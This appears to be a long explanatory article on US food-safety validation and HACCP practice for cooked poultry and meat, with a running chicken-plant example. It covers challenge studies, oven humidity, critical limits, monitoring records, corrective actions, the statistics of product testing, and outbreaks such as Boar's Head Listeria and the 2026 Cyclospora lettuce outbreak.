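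If an acid spray misses a tenth of the carcass and the bacteria are spread evenly, it can remove at most 90% of them, a 1-log reduction, however strong the acid is. The plant could record the correct concentration, pressure and contact time all day without noticing the missed area.

After the 90 days, a plant can stop checking parameters that shouldn't change, such as the type of equipment or the recipe, but it has to check them again if it changes them. If a company uses the same process at another site, the scientific support still applies, but the new site has to collect its own in-plant data. Two manufacturers' spray cabinets may deliver different amounts of liquid, for example, so the same settings may not give the same treatment.

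The Codex Alimentarius *Guidelines for the Validation of Food Safety Control Measures* (2008) allow a business to use scientific literature, experiments, data from normal production, mathematical models or surveys, separately or in combination. They give three to six weeks of full-scale production as an example of how long to collect production data. US plants, by contrast, always need both scientific support and data from their own production. They can collect those data while selling the food, whereas Codex places validation before full production.

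Some commenters told FSIS that it was changing the meaning of "validation", and FSIS replied that its 1996 rule had already described both kinds of evidence. The commenters had a point if they were thinking of the Codex definition, which doesn't cover whether a business can carry out the control. The American approach is less tidy, but it would have had a better chance of catching the veal problem, because the sprays might have worked well in a study that covered the whole carcass.

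### When the customer does the cooking

When a plant sells food that isn't ready to eat and relies on the customer to kill the bacteria, the cooking instructions on the package are a safety control, and the plant has to validate them too.

In 2007, frozen pot pies caused an outbreak of salmonellosis. The poultry in them was already cooked, but the vegetables and dough were raw, and tests found Salmonella in the filling of two pies from patients' homes. The package gave different preparation times in different places. The right time also depended on the microwave's wattage, which most of the interviewed patients didn't know. Some had skipped the resting time or heated several pies at once.

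The second outbreak had a simpler cause. Between December 2010 and March 2011, Salmonella from turkey burgers made 12 people ill, three of whom went to hospital. The producer recalled 54,960 pounds (about 25 tonnes) of burgers. FSIS found that the cooking instructions did not guarantee a safe temperature, so a customer who followed them could still have eaten live Salmonella.

To validate cooking instructions for ground poultry patties, FSIS suggests that a plant cook its thickest and widest patties, both frozen and thawed, on electric and gas stoves and on gas and charcoal grills. The plant then checks that they reach a temperature and time from the FSIS tables. Such trials would probably have caught the turkey burger problem. They would have helped less with the pot pies unless someone had thought to test cooking three in the microwave at once. Codex allows for surveys that test whether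 customers understand a label, which would help with confusing instructions but not with customers who ignore them.

### Designing a challenge study

If no published study fits, a plant can commission a challenge study, in which microbiologists add dangerous bacteria to the food, put it through the process and count the survivors. They work in a laboratory or a pilot plant because nobody should deliberately bring Salmonella into a food factory. The study therefore has to simulate the commercial process closely, or the plant will have the same problem as the bologna maker.

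For cooking studies, FSIS recommends a mixture of at least five strains of Salmonella. Some should come from human illness and some from meat or poultry, and ideally some should tolerate heat well. The agency doesn't require Senftenberg 775W, the strain from the chicken blood experiment. That strain survives heat so much better than other pathogens that a plant using it might cook its food far more than necessary. FSIS had suggested it for jerky studies when Senftenberg was among the ten most common Salmonella types in the agency's own tests, but Senftenberg has since dropped out of the top ten.

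The starting count should be at least 2 logs higher than the reduction the plant wants to show. To demonstrate the 7-log reduction required for cooked poultry, the chicken plant's laboratory would need to start with 9 logs, or a billion cells per gram. That would leave about 100 cells per gram at the end, roughly the fewest that McMinn and colleagues could count on their plates.

The experiments behind the familiar cooking tables do not meet this standard. Goodfellow and Brown started with about 7.2 logs of bacteria, so they could have demonstrated a reduction of about 5 logs directly. The rest of the reduction in the tables came from extrapolation, which plants that commission challenge studies usually want to avoid.

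Every study also needs controls. Microbiologists typically process some food without added bacteria, to check that the bacteria they count came from their own mixture. They also leave some inoculated food uncooked. If the bacteria in that food die too, something other than the heat is killing them.

Under a 2010 NACMCF protocol that FSIS still uses, laboratories should analyse at least two samples at each time point, and preferably three or more. They should then repeat the whole experiment with a different lot of meat and a fresh batch of bacteria. Two repetitions are usually enough with three samples per time point, but a study with only two samples needs more. Either way, each time point has at least six counts. The repetitions matter more than the extra samples, because three samples from one lot of chicken can show that the counts are consistent but not whether the next lot will behave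 the same way.

A plant can test its own oven with live bacteria by using a surrogate, a harmless organism that is at least as hard to kill as the pathogen under the same process. FSIS accepts Enterococcus faecium in place of Salmonella for cooking ground beef, and almond processors use it to test their pasteurisers. The strain must be safe, since others cause infections in hospital patients. For ground jerky, University of Wisconsin researchers found that two strains of the harmless bacterium Pediococcus were about as heat-resistant as Salmonella.

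A surrogate that resists heat may not resist acid, so one that works for an oven may be useless for fermented sausage. Before relying on a surrogate, researchers have to put it and the pathogen through the same treatment, or two very similar ones, and show that their numbers fall in a consistent relationship. Food plants often test for ordinary E. coli as a sign of poor hygiene, but FSIS knew of no strong evidence that these tests could replace tests for E. coli O157:H7.

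### How humidity dropped out

Oven humidity is the clearest example of a parameter that was dropped when limits moved from the laboratory to the factory. Dry air cools the surface of the meat and makes Salmonella there harder to kill, as in Goodfellow and Brown's small roasts.

Plants can measure the cooling with a wet-bulb thermometer. Its tip is wrapped in wet cloth, so it reads roughly the temperature of a moist food surface. If the air in an oven is at 170 °F (77 °C) and the wet-bulb reading is 125 °F (52 °C), the relative humidity is about 28%. At 125 °F, Goodfellow and Brown's Salmonella took about an hour to fall by 1 log, so bacteria on the surface will die slowly while it stays at that temperature, even though the air is hot enough to kill them quickly.

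The roast beef regulations of the 1970s and 1980s therefore prescribed humidity as well as time and temperature. Appendix A, the optional guidance that replaced them in 1999, has a table whose rows list only a temperature and a time, so it is easy to copy a row without the humidity that makes it valid. FSIS later admitted that some of its recommendations had been vague, and found that plants had "misunderstood or overlooked" others. Some plants had set their ovens to the temperature that the table gives for the centre of the meat, which doesn't ensure that the centre reaches it.

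According to Food Safety Magazine, FSIS revised Appendix A largely to clarify the humidity requirement. The 2021 version applies the requirement to all cooked products, including poultry, unless the plant can show that it isn't needed, and gives plants four options for meeting it.

| What the plant does | For how long | Which processes can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Injects steam continuously | Half the cooking time or 1 hour, whichever is longer | At least 1 hour of cooking, to 145 °F or above |
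| Seals the oven | Half the cooking time or 1 hour, whichever is longer | At least 1 hour of cooking, to 145 °F or above |
| Keeps relative humidity at 90% or more | A quarter of the cooking time or 1 hour, whichever is longer | At least 1 hour of cooking, to any temperature |
| Keeps relative humidity at 90% | The whole cooking time | Any |

The evidence for the sealed oven and the steam is weaker than the table suggests, because no recent research has validated either. One study found that roast beef needed a relative humidity of at least 30%, and FSIS believes, from what its inspectors have seen, that sealed and steam-injected ovens stay above that. FSIS also knows of no plant that found Salmonella or caused an outbreak while monitoring effectively and following its guidance on time, temperature and humidity. That is reassuring but not a strict test, since investigators who look hard enough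 after an outbreak will often find some lapse in monitoring.

Products that hold their own moisture, such as meat in a sealed bag or under water, don't need added humidity. Meat on a grill doesn't need it either, because direct heat kills the surface bacteria before they can adapt. FSIS also exempts pieces of 10 pounds (4.5 kg) or more in an oven at 250 °F or above, citing Goodfellow and Brown's 1978 experiment with large roasts. It exempts sausages in natural casings too, although it has asked researchers to find out whether the casings hold in enough moisture.

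### The six gaps

The chicken plant can't use any of the four options. Its dice cook in minutes, which rules out the first three rows of the table. Its oven also runs well above 212 °F (100 °C), where 90% relative humidity is impossible at normal air pressure. Relative humidity is the water vapour in the air as a percentage of the amount that would saturate it at that temperature. That amount rises with temperature, so at 302 °F (150 °C) even an oven full of pure steam reaches about 21%.

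FSIS uses the term "scientific gap" for cases where a common process can't meet the guideline's parameters and nobody has adequately studied that process. It lists six such gaps and lets plants keep using parameters from the 1999 guidance until researchers fill them.

| Process | Examples | What plants can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Short cooking in a very hot oven | Chicken tenders, meatballs | Humidity |
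| Microwave cooking without humidity control | Sliced bacon | Humidity |
| Other ovens without humidity control | Rotisserie chicken, barbecue | Humidity |
| Cooking inside an edible wrapping | Empanadas, dumplings | Humidity |
| Drying before moist cooking | Country ham cooked once in a bag | Proof that drying hasn't made the bacteria heat-tolerant |
| Heating for more than six hours | Large hams, brisket | The time limit for warming up |

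The permission has conditions. If a plant in one of these gaps misses its limit, it probably won't be able to show that the food is safe without testing it. If anyone finds Salmonella in the product, the plant has to show that undercooking wasn't the root cause before it can keep using the old parameters. A broken oven seal doesn't count as a gap. Outside the gaps, a plant that relies on the guideline has to follow all the parameters that apply to its product, as FSIS stressed when it announced the 2021 version.

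FSIS suggests several ways to reduce the risk. The chicken plant could track the wet-bulb temperature, cook for longer, commission a challenge study or test finished chicken for Salmonella. It already follows another suggestion, a higher final temperature, by cooking to 165 °F when the table would allow 160 °F with a short hold. FSIS doesn't think there is enough evidence yet to recommend one wet-bulb reading for all products.

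The gap for short, hot cooking matters in practice. In impingement ovens, McMinn, Sindelar and colleagues found that Salmonella fell by less than D-values predicted when the food cooked for four minutes or less. However, FSIS found Salmonella in only 0.05% to 0.06% of the ready-to-eat products it tested, according to Food Safety Magazine. The magazine also reports that several Salmonella outbreaks from such products seemed to come from contamination after cooking or poor hygiene rather than undercooking. The gaps therefore probably do little harm overall, but positives are too rare to identify which ovens are close to failing.

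Otherwise, every producer of chicken tenders would have to pay for its own study or stop production. FSIS acknowledges that individual studies may not be cost-effective for common products. One good study of short, hot cooking could serve hundreds of plants if someone carried it out.

### Who supplies the science now

For decades, much of the shared science came through NACMCF. It wrote the American version of the seven principles and the protocol for challenge studies, and it advised the Department of Agriculture, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. On 6 March 2025, the Department of Agriculture announced it was terminating the committee. According to The New Lede's *Decision to axe advisory groups could spell trouble for US food safety* (2025), the department ordered all work to stop immediately, citing a 19 February executive order to shrink the federal bureaucracy.

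The department closed its committee on meat and poultry inspection at the same time, Henderson (2025) reported the next day in *Key Federal Food Safety Advisory Committees, NACMCF and NACMPI, Have Been Terminated*. That committee had reviewed a draft of the validation guideline in 2011 and suggested improvements. In April 2025, a coalition of consumer, industry and public health groups wrote to the Secretary of Agriculture asking to bring both committees back (Consumer Federation of America, 2025). The department does not appear to have done so.

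The committee's existing advice remains in use, and laboratories can still follow the 2010 protocol. But FSIS has lost an outside group that could settle disputed questions for all three agencies, such as which wet-bulb temperature is high enough or how to treat nonlinear survival curves.

FSIS sends research requests to universities and to the Agricultural Research Service, the Department of Agriculture's scientific arm, which is being reorganised. In October 2026, a federal judge blocked the department for at least two months from closing offices and cutting or relocating staff. *Judge delays USDA's reorganization plan* (Beach, 2026) reports that the changes had already halted research on Cyclospora, a parasite that causes diarrhoea. Food Safety Magazine reported that FSIS also planned to move about 200 jobs from Washington to Iowa and Georgia, and that the Georgia site would gain microbiology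 capacity. It isn't clear how much of this the judge's order delays.

Universities now do much of the validation work. The University of Wisconsin–Madison has produced the newer D-values, run the pilot-plant tests and built the Hydrated Surface Lethality calculator. In *Validated thermal lethality data and a new tool for ensuring safety* (McMinn, 2026), the calculator's developer explains that it estimates the kill at the surface of the meat as well as at the centre, and that plants can use its output in their validation records. He reports that cooking to 160 °F in the pilot plant reduced all three pathogens by more than 6.5 logs in roast beef, turkey breast and ham.

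These results are useful to the chicken plant, but they come from products that cook much more slowly than dice on a belt. Another weakness is that the same small group of researchers measures the D-values, tests them and builds the software that applies them, partly with money from the meat industry. Other scientists review the papers before publication, but a plant that wants a second opinion on how to use them now has to find and pay for its own process authority.

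## Monitoring, records and what happens after a deviation

By the end of its 90-day validation period, the chicken plant has evidence that its oven can cook every piece to 165 °F. After that, it must show every day that the oven has done so. US rules let the plant choose the method, but its plan must list what workers will measure and how often, and the plant must keep documents that justify both choices.

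### The coldest piece

A temperature reading helps only if it comes from the piece most likely to be undercooked. Ovens have cold spots, and FSIS warns that oven temperatures also vary with the season. Alternating or rotating dampers in newer smokehouses move the hot air around, which reduces but doesn't eliminate temperature differences within the oven. The chicken plant therefore needs to know which part of its belt runs coolest and to check again when the season changes.

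Small pieces are hard to measure because they start cooling as soon as they leave the oven. For bacon slices too thin to hold a probe, FSIS suggests cutting one slice twice as thick and measuring that, since the thinner ones should be at least as hot. Folding a slice around the probe gives inaccurate readings. For bacon bits, workers can pile the pieces around the thermometer. The chicken plant would do better to put the probe into its largest diced pieces, because a pile gives roughly the average temperature of many pieces and can hide a cold one.

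Some fried foods are too thin or too hard for any of these methods. For those, FSIS accepts a colour score or a count of the pieces that look crisp all over, partly because nobody has linked these foods to an outbreak.

### Room for error in the limit

If a thermometer is accurate to within 1 °F, a reading of 165 °F could come from chicken at 164 °F. FSIS therefore tells a plant that needs its product to reach 165 °F to set its critical limit no lower than 166 °F, and to keep its reasoning and the thermometer's specifications on file. The chicken plant raises the critical limit in its plan to 166 °F.

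One degree makes little difference here. With a z-value of 10 °F, Salmonella takes about 26% longer to die at 164 °F than at 165 °F, which adds a second or two to a hold of 4 to 9 seconds. With a thermometer accurate only to within 5 °F, the chicken could be at 160 °F when the display reads 165 °F, and the hold would need to be about three times as long. The plant would then have to raise its limit to 170 °F or buy a better thermometer.

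Other instruments need the same allowance. Food Safety Magazine reports that FSIS's 2017 guidance called for measurements accurate to 1 minute, 1 °F and 5% humidity. A plant that must keep its oven at 90% relative humidity would therefore need a reading of 95% to be sure. A one-minute error matters little in a two-hour hold at 130 °F, but a timer with that error can't time a hold of 14 to 27 seconds at 160 °F, which gives the chicken plant another reason to rely on temperature alone.

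The limit is also the wrong temperature to aim for, because pieces vary. Suppose the dice temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 °F. About 16% of the pieces fall below 166 °F if the average is 168 °F, but only about one in 740 does if the average is 172 °F. The plant therefore sets an operating target, say 172 °F, and adjusts the oven when readings drift below it. A higher target costs money, since hotter chicken loses more water and the plant has less weight to sell.

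### How often to check

Workers at the chicken plant probe several pieces every half hour. If a fault cools the oven for ten minutes and then clears, they have about a one in three chance of measuring during the fault.

The interval between checks also determines how much food the plant has to hold after a bad reading. If the line cooks a tonne an hour, a bad reading puts up to 500 kg in doubt with half-hourly checks and up to a tonne with hourly checks.

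A recorder that logs the oven's air temperature continuously could catch the ten-minute fault, but it doesn't measure the chicken's temperature. FSIS strongly encourages plants to measure the product, but lets them use the oven temperature if the product and process are consistent and the plant has enough data linking oven temperature to product temperature. That link holds only under the conditions in which the plant collected the data, including the belt speed, the load and the temperature of the raw meat.

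After a fault, a plant that records only the oven temperature may also be unable to use the growth models and may have to test the product instead. The chicken plant can avoid this by running a continuous recorder in the oven and probing the dice as well.

These readings all depend on calibration. Suppose the plant tests its probe on Friday and finds it reads 3 °F high. Every reading since the last good test is suspect, and chicken recorded at 167 °F may have reached only 164 °F. If the plant tests the probe each morning before shipping the previous day's chicken, the suspect food is still in the plant's cooler. If it tests the probe once a month, it may have to recall several weeks of production.

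### Five recalls with good records

Five recalls of undercooked ready-to-eat poultry took place in 2016 and 2017. In each case, the plant had records showing that it had met its critical limit of 160 or 165 °F, but FSIS concluded that undercooked pieces might have reached customers.

Investigators found that workers had taken temperatures away from the coldest spot, or had recorded the average of several readings instead of the lowest. If a worker probes five pieces and gets 158, 166, 168, 170 and 173 °F, the average is 167 °F, which meets a limit of 166 °F. But Salmonella in the coldest piece, at 158 °F, dies at only about a sixth of the rate at the limit.

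They also found reasons why some pieces were cold:

- The raw product was partly frozen.
- The plant had sped up the belt.
- The oven was cooler than normal and the food spent less time at its final temperature.
- The oven held more product than it could heat.
- Workers had stacked bags of food in a water bath, so the water didn't surround every bag.

Partly frozen meat is a particular problem because melting ice takes as much heat as warming the same weight of water by 80 °C. A piece with an icy centre can leave the oven much cooler than the piece beside it. A plant that relies on oven temperature could miss this, or a belt running too fast, because the recorded air temperature might look normal in both cases.

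Federal rules require a plant to reassess its HACCP plan at least once a year and whenever a change in its raw materials, processing methods or production volume could affect the hazard analysis. But a supervisor who speeds up the belt to finish a large order may not consider that a process change. To avoid missing such changes, the chicken plant could log belt speed, load and raw meat temperature alongside the probe readings.

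### What the record must contain

In a separate 2017 recall of cooked poultry, the plant had not documented its monitoring at all, according to FSIS. Even if much of the poultry was properly cooked, the plant had no records to prove it. Under the meat and poultry rules, FSIS can find a HACCP system inadequate solely because the plant failed to keep the required records.

The current federal regulations, *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (eCFR), require the log to contain the actual times and temperatures, not just a tick beside "limit met". Workers must make each entry when they take the measurement, include the date and time, and sign or initial it. The plant must also record its calibrations, its corrective actions, and the product's name, code or lot.

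Before the plant ships any chicken, someone must review that chicken's records to confirm that they are complete, that every critical limit was met, and that the plant dealt properly with any deviation. Where practicable, the reviewer should not be the person who wrote the records. It is preferable, but not required, that the reviewer have HACCP training. Only people who write, reassess or change the plan must have that training, so the worker who takes the chicken's temperature may have none.

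A falsified log is harder to notice than an empty one because it can look perfect. The rules make falsification harder by requiring that entries be made immediately, that each one name the person responsible, and that supervisors watch the monitoring directly. A reviewer can also compare the log with an independent record. If the oven's chart shows a power cut from 10:20 to 10:50 and the log gives a normal chicken temperature at 10:45, the worker probably invented the reading. Plants that keep records on computers need controls that protect the data and signatures from tampering.

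Canned food has a tighter deadline. The FDA requires a qualified representative of management to review all processing records within one working day of the heat treatment and before the food leaves the plant. The reviewer must sign or initial the records, including the recording thermometer's chart, and date them. A canner must also record where it first sent its products, so it can trace them in a recall. eCFR's *Equipment and procedures* requires at least one temperature-indicating device on each retort. For canned meat and poultry, eCFR's *Processing and production records* also requires plants to record the container's code and size and the food's minimum temperature when heating starts. A can that starts colder needs longer to reach a lethal temperature at its centre.

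For most other food, the preventive-controls rules that followed the 2011 act require records to be signed or initialled and, where appropriate, to include a lot code (eCFR).

| Food | How long the plant keeps its monitoring records |
|---|---|
| Refrigerated meat and poultry | At least 1 year |
| Frozen, preserved or shelf-stable meat and poultry | At least 2 years |
| Food under the preventive-controls rules | At least 2 years |
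| Acidified food | 3 years from manufacture |

The last two figures come from PocketLaw's *Requirements for record retention* and FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 21. Food and Drugs § 21.114.100 Records*. The retention periods roughly follow how long people keep the food. After six months, a meat plant can move its logs off site if it can bring them back within 24 hours of an inspector's request.

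### From a bad reading to a decision

At 2:00 the chicken plant's probe reads 161 °F in one piece. The readings at 1:30 met the critical limit, so the plant holds the 500 kg cooked between the two checks. The rules require the plant to find and remove the cause, bring the cooking step back under control, prevent a repeat, and keep any harmful product off the market.

The supervisor finds that someone loaded the belt too heavily, so the dice overlapped. FSIS lists overlapping product as a common cause of cooking deviations, along with power failures and broken equipment. Plants must trace the cause of every deviation at a critical control point, however small, because an uncorrected fault is likely to come back more often and get worse.

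The plant still has to decide what to do with the 500 kg. FSIS suggests first checking whether the food met the time and temperature in a different row of the same cooking table. For example, a beef plant that misses its limit of 158 °F can release the meat if it stayed at 154 °F or above for 27 seconds. Poultry needs up to 27 seconds at 160 °F. Allowing for the thermometer's error, the coldest piece reached at least 160 °F, but one spot reading doesn't show how long it stayed there.

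If a data logger travelled through the oven with the dice, the plant can calculate the F-value from the logger's record. Suppose the logger was in the coldest piece, and the plant assumes that 27 seconds at 160 °F gives a 7-log reduction, with a z-value of 10 °F.

| Time and temperature at the centre | Equivalent seconds at 160 °F | Log reduction so far |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds at 155 °F, heating | 6.3 | 1.6 |
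| 10 seconds at 158 °F, heating | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 seconds at 160 °F | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 10 seconds at 158 °F, cooling | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 15 seconds at 155 °F, cooling | 4.7 | 7.4 |

The total passes 7 logs only because bacteria keep dying while the chicken cools. That margin is too small for the plant to rely on. D-values have also overstated the kill in similar ovens, and this one has no humidity control. FSIS advises plants to consult a process authority before they use such a calculation.

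Recooking is often cheaper than testing, but FSIS allows it only if the plant met all the other critical operating parameters in the first cook and meets them again in the second. The plant also has to account for bacteria that grew during the first warm-up, while the meat sat on hold, and during the second warm-up. In FSIS's example, a model predicts that E. coli O157:H7 in roast beef grew by 3 logs after a long delay, so the second cook has to achieve a 9.5-log reduction instead of 6.5. If the first cook was too dry, the surviving bacteria may have become more heat-tolerant, and FSIS knows of no research that validates a way to recook such meat.

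If the plant chooses to test instead, FSIS recommends sampling at least 10 to 15 products from the lot. The laboratory tests for Listeria as well as Salmonella, because Salmonella, the plant's usual indicator for other bacteria, is reliable only when the plant has followed the process in its scientific support. To save money, the laboratory can combine three 25-gram samples into each Salmonella test, so 15 samples need only five tests. Testing can still miss rare contamination. If any test is positive, the whole lot is adulterated, and the plant has to recook or destroy it.

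To prevent a repeat, the plant might install a bar that levels the dice into a single layer and add belt loading to the half-hourly checks. If the dice overlap again the following week, FSIS would treat the repeated deviations as evidence that the plant can't control its process.

### When recooking can't make the food safe

A power failure can leave a large turkey roll lukewarm for hours. If the roll exceeds the six-hour limit for warming up, a second cook may not make it safe, because S. aureus may already have made its toxin. The plant then has to estimate how much the bacteria grew, using a model such as Staphtox or the University of Wisconsin's Therm 2.0.

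The accuracy of the estimate depends on the temperature record. Therm 2.0 doesn't fill in temperatures between entries, so FSIS recommends entering one at least every 30 minutes. A plant with larger gaps can assume that the meat warmed steadily between two readings. That is risky if the meat may have lingered between 90 and 120 °F, where S. aureus grows fastest, because the estimate would then understate the growth.

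If a validated model predicts less than 3 logs of S. aureus growth, FSIS lets the plant release the food, provided the plant has also dealt with the other bacteria. At 3 logs or more, the plant must test for toxins. But elsewhere in the same guideline, FSIS uses the safer 2-log limit that the six-hour rule is based on. Growth of 2.9 logs would take S. aureus from its usual count on raw meat almost to the level that can cause illness, so a model would have to be accurate to a tenth of a log to justify releasing that food.

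The laboratory should test for the toxin rather than for live S. aureus, because the oven may have killed the cells after they made the toxin. It also shouldn't combine samples, since mixing contaminated meat with clean meat could dilute the toxin below the level the test can detect. If the laboratory finds any toxin, the plant has to destroy the lot.

Slow cooling after the oven raises the same question about spore-forming bacteria. Food Safety Magazine reports that FSIS, in its 2017 guidance, told plants to destroy product if they estimated growth above the limit for either C. perfringens or C. botulinum. For plants that tested for C. perfringens, FSIS gave a ten-sample plan that allowed at most two samples with 100 to 500 cells per gram and none with more than 500.

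### The warm warehouse

Cooked chicken also has to stay cold after it leaves the chiller. On 17 October 2026, Kayem Foods, a Massachusetts meat company, recalled about 1.58 million pounds (719 tonnes) of ready-to-eat meat and poultry that may have become too warm in storage. FSIS's *Kayem Foods Inc. Recalls Meat and Poultry Products* (2026) classifies the recall as Class I, the category for food that has a reasonable probability of causing serious illness or death. FSIS had no confirmed reports of illness.

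On 1 October, a retail customer complained that a delivery was warm. Kayem investigated and found temperature deviations in a warehouse cooler. The company blamed a malfunction in the cooling system and said it had stored and shipped the recalled food between 7 June and 14 October, according to ABC News' *Nearly 1.6 million pounds of meat voluntarily recalled nationwide* (2026). If the fault began near the start of that period, it lasted almost four months before the complaint. The dates also suggest that Kayem was still shipping affected food almost two weeks after the complaint.

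Spread evenly over those dates, the recall covers about 5.6 tonnes a day. If someone had checked the cooler's temperature every day and had the authority to stop shipments, Kayem might have had to hold a few tonnes instead of recalling 719. FSIS doesn't give the temperatures in its notice or say whether Kayem was recording them or treated the cooler as a critical control point. If the cooler was a critical control point, the review before shipment should have caught the problem. If storage temperature was outside the HACCP plan, the reviewer could have approved every shipment without looking at the cooler's records.

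## What a met limit does not show

The chicken plant logs the temperatures of a few pieces of chicken every half hour. It wants to know whether the people who eat the chicken will stay healthy, and it uses temperature as a proxy for that. Even a good proxy can mislead, because food can become unsafe after it is measured. Kayem, for example, may have cooked its meat properly before its warehouse cooler failed.

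### What the thermometer can't confirm

A reading of 166 °F means a 7-log reduction only if the study behind the limit applies to this chicken and this oven. Even a 7-log reduction makes the chicken safe only if the raw meat was no more contaminated than FSIS assumed and no bacteria reached the chicken after cooking. One can calculate the size of each possible error from FSIS's worst-case serving, which starts with 5.4 million Salmonella cells.

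| What happened | Log reduction in the oven | Average living cells in the serving |
|---|---|---|
| Every assumption held | 7 | 0.5 |
| The raw meat carried ten times FSIS's worst-case load | 7 | 5 |
| The bacteria took twice as long to die as those in the study | 3.5 | about 1,700 |
| A dirty slicer added one cell to every 10 g after cooking | 7 | about 10 |

The log would look the same in all four cases. If the oven cools down, a worker will probably see it within half an hour. But if the raw meat becomes dirtier or a tougher strain arrives, every reading stays normal and the first sign may be sick customers. A long run of good readings therefore shows that the plant has met its limit, but it is weaker evidence that the limit is right. The bologna maker whose study didn't match its casings had this problem, and the poultry plants whose workers probed the wrong pieces had it for a different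 reason.

Someone therefore also has to check from time to time that the food is as safe as the temperatures imply, and the obvious way is to test it.

### Why testing the food can't replace the limit

If a share p of the portions in a batch is contaminated, a randomly chosen portion is clean with probability 1 − p. The chance that n random samples all miss the contamination is:

(1 − p)^n

| Share of portions contaminated | Chance that 60 samples all miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
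|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 29 |
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |

Sixty clean samples are good evidence that a batch isn't heavily contaminated, but they can easily miss contamination at lower rates. If 1% of a batch of 100,000 portions is contaminated, 1,000 portions could make someone ill. The plant can't test every portion because testing destroys the food.

The table is also optimistic because it assumes a perfect test. If the test detects only a share s of the contaminated samples, the formula becomes (1 − ps)^n. With 5% contamination and a test that detects half the contaminated samples, 60 samples miss the contamination 22% of the time instead of 4.6%. The table also assumes random samples. If a fault contaminates the chicken for twenty minutes and the worker collects all 60 samples in the next hour, the laboratory will find nothing.

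Tests can also give false positives. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is contaminated and the test wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Among 100,000 samples, the laboratory would get about 100 true positives and 1,000 false ones, so about ten in eleven positives would be wrong. The Department of Agriculture now calls some Salmonella tests that it had approved for chicken products unsatisfactory because of false positives, according to Beach (2026), in *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing*. Consumer Reports wants the department to publish what it knows about those tests.

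Food Safety Magazine's *Ex Ante or Ex Post Food Safety Strategies* follows the statistical argument to the conclusion that testing finished products cannot achieve food safety. That is true if testing is the only defence. But the article also reports about 713 food recalls in the United States between 2000 and 2003, roughly 43% of which began after somebody found pathogens in the food. Testing evidently catches some contamination, so it is still worth doing even though it misses some, as long as the plant doesn't treat a negative result as proof that the food is safe.

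### Listeria after the oven

The deadliest recent American example of harm that arose after cooking involved liverwurst. Between May and November 2024, Listeria from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, infected 61 people in 19 states, according to FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025). Sixty were hospitalized and ten died. The median age of those infected was 78.

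The review's main finding was poor sanitation in a plant where Listeria could settle, and its list of possible causes doesn't include undercooking. Listeria grows at temperatures as low as 34 °F (1 °C), and it forms thin films that workers have to scrub off equipment. If one cell lands on a slice of liverwurst and the number of cells doubles every two days, there will be about 16,000 after four weeks in the refrigerator.

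US rules give plants three ways to control Listeria on ready-to-eat meat that is exposed after cooking. They can both treat the product again to kill the bacteria and use an ingredient or process that slows their growth, do only one of these, or rely on cleaning alone, as the Jarratt plant did. A plant that relies on cleaning alone has no second barrier if the cleaning fails, and cleaning is hard to express as a single number that workers can check every half hour.

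Inspectors from Virginia's agriculture department, which inspected the plant on behalf of FSIS, did see the warning signs. Before production began, they found meat and fat from the previous day on equipment. They saw condensation dripping onto exposed product, a fan blowing condensation at product, and cracks and holes in the floor that could hold water. The plant had to correct each violation, but they kept coming back. FSIS concluded that inspectors need the training and tools to recognise when many small failures amount to a large one.

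FSIS product testing never identified the problem, even though the agency sampled the plant every month, the highest frequency in its routine programme. This isn't surprising, because 12 monthly samples would all have missed Listeria 54% of the time if it had been in 5% of the plant's packages, and 89% of the time if it had been in 1%. Across the country, FSIS took about 15,000 such samples from roughly 2,600 plants in the 2023 fiscal year, and about 28 of them (0.187%) were positive.

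Even investigators who knew they were looking for Listeria found it in only one of the 81 samples they collected at the plant on 24 and 25 July 2024. Twenty of the samples were of product, 60 were from surfaces and one was of brine. The positive sample came from a pallet jack, a hand truck for moving pallets, which travelled between the raw and ready-to-eat areas. All 20 product samples were clean, but that would happen 36% of the time if 5% of the product were contaminated. The proof came from outside the plant, when Maryland's health department found Listeria in an unopened package from a shop, and genetic sequencing matched it to the strain from the patients.

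Boar's Head first recalled about 207,500 pounds (94 tonnes) of meat. Four days later it extended the recall to everything the plant had made since 10 May, more than 7 million pounds (3,200 tonnes). It closed the plant indefinitely in September.

### Food that nobody cooks

In the summer of 2026, shredded iceberg lettuce caused the largest US outbreak on record of Cyclospora, a parasite that spreads through human faeces. FDA's *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026) gives a final count of 12,883 confirmed illnesses in 21 states, 570 hospitalizations and two deaths. Many patients had eaten at Taco Bell. More than 1,000 people were infected on the worst day, according to CDC's *Cyclospora Outbreak Linked to Iceberg Lettuce* (2026).

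Cooking can kill the parasite, and CDC advises heating produce to at least 158 °F (70 °C), but people rarely cook lettuce. Washing can't guarantee removal, so a processor could meet its wash-water limit all day and still ship contaminated lettuce. The cooked chicken plant can rely on cooking to control almost any pathogen in the raw meat, but a lettuce processor has to keep the parasite out from the start, which means controlling irrigation water, sewage and the hygiene of field workers on many farms.

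Health officials identified the lettuce mainly by asking sick people what they had eaten. Michigan officials analysed the meals of 190 patients who had been to Taco Bell, and 90% reported eating iceberg lettuce. The FDA then traced the restaurants' supplies to a single company, Taylor Farms de Mexico, which recalled its lettuce from central Mexico on 17 July. The next day the FDA announced that a sample of the company's lettuce had tested positive, but a day later it withdrew the result as a false positive. The recall stood because the interviews and shipping records supported it without any laboratory result.

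FDA inspectors later sampled water, soil, sediment and lettuce in Mexico. Two samples tested positive for Cyclospora, one from the processing plant's wastewater tank and one from a grower's drainage ditch, according to Beach (2026), *FDA found Cyclospora at Taylor Farms lettuce operation*. The FDA says this isn't enough evidence to determine how the lettuce became contaminated. Mexican regulators had found no Cyclospora in lettuce or water at the facility, and the FDA had not visited the site for more than seven years, according to KSL's *Cyclospora found at Mexican farm linked to lettuce outbreak, FDA says*, an Associated Press report.

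A hazard can also go uncontrolled because the plan omits it. If a team leaves Cyclospora out of its hazard analysis, the plan has no control point, limit or log for it. The FDA seems to think this has been happening. Its new ten-point plan includes inspecting more importers so that they treat Cyclospora as a hazard when they assess their suppliers (Beach, 2026, *FDA announces plan to address Cyclospora on fresh produce*).

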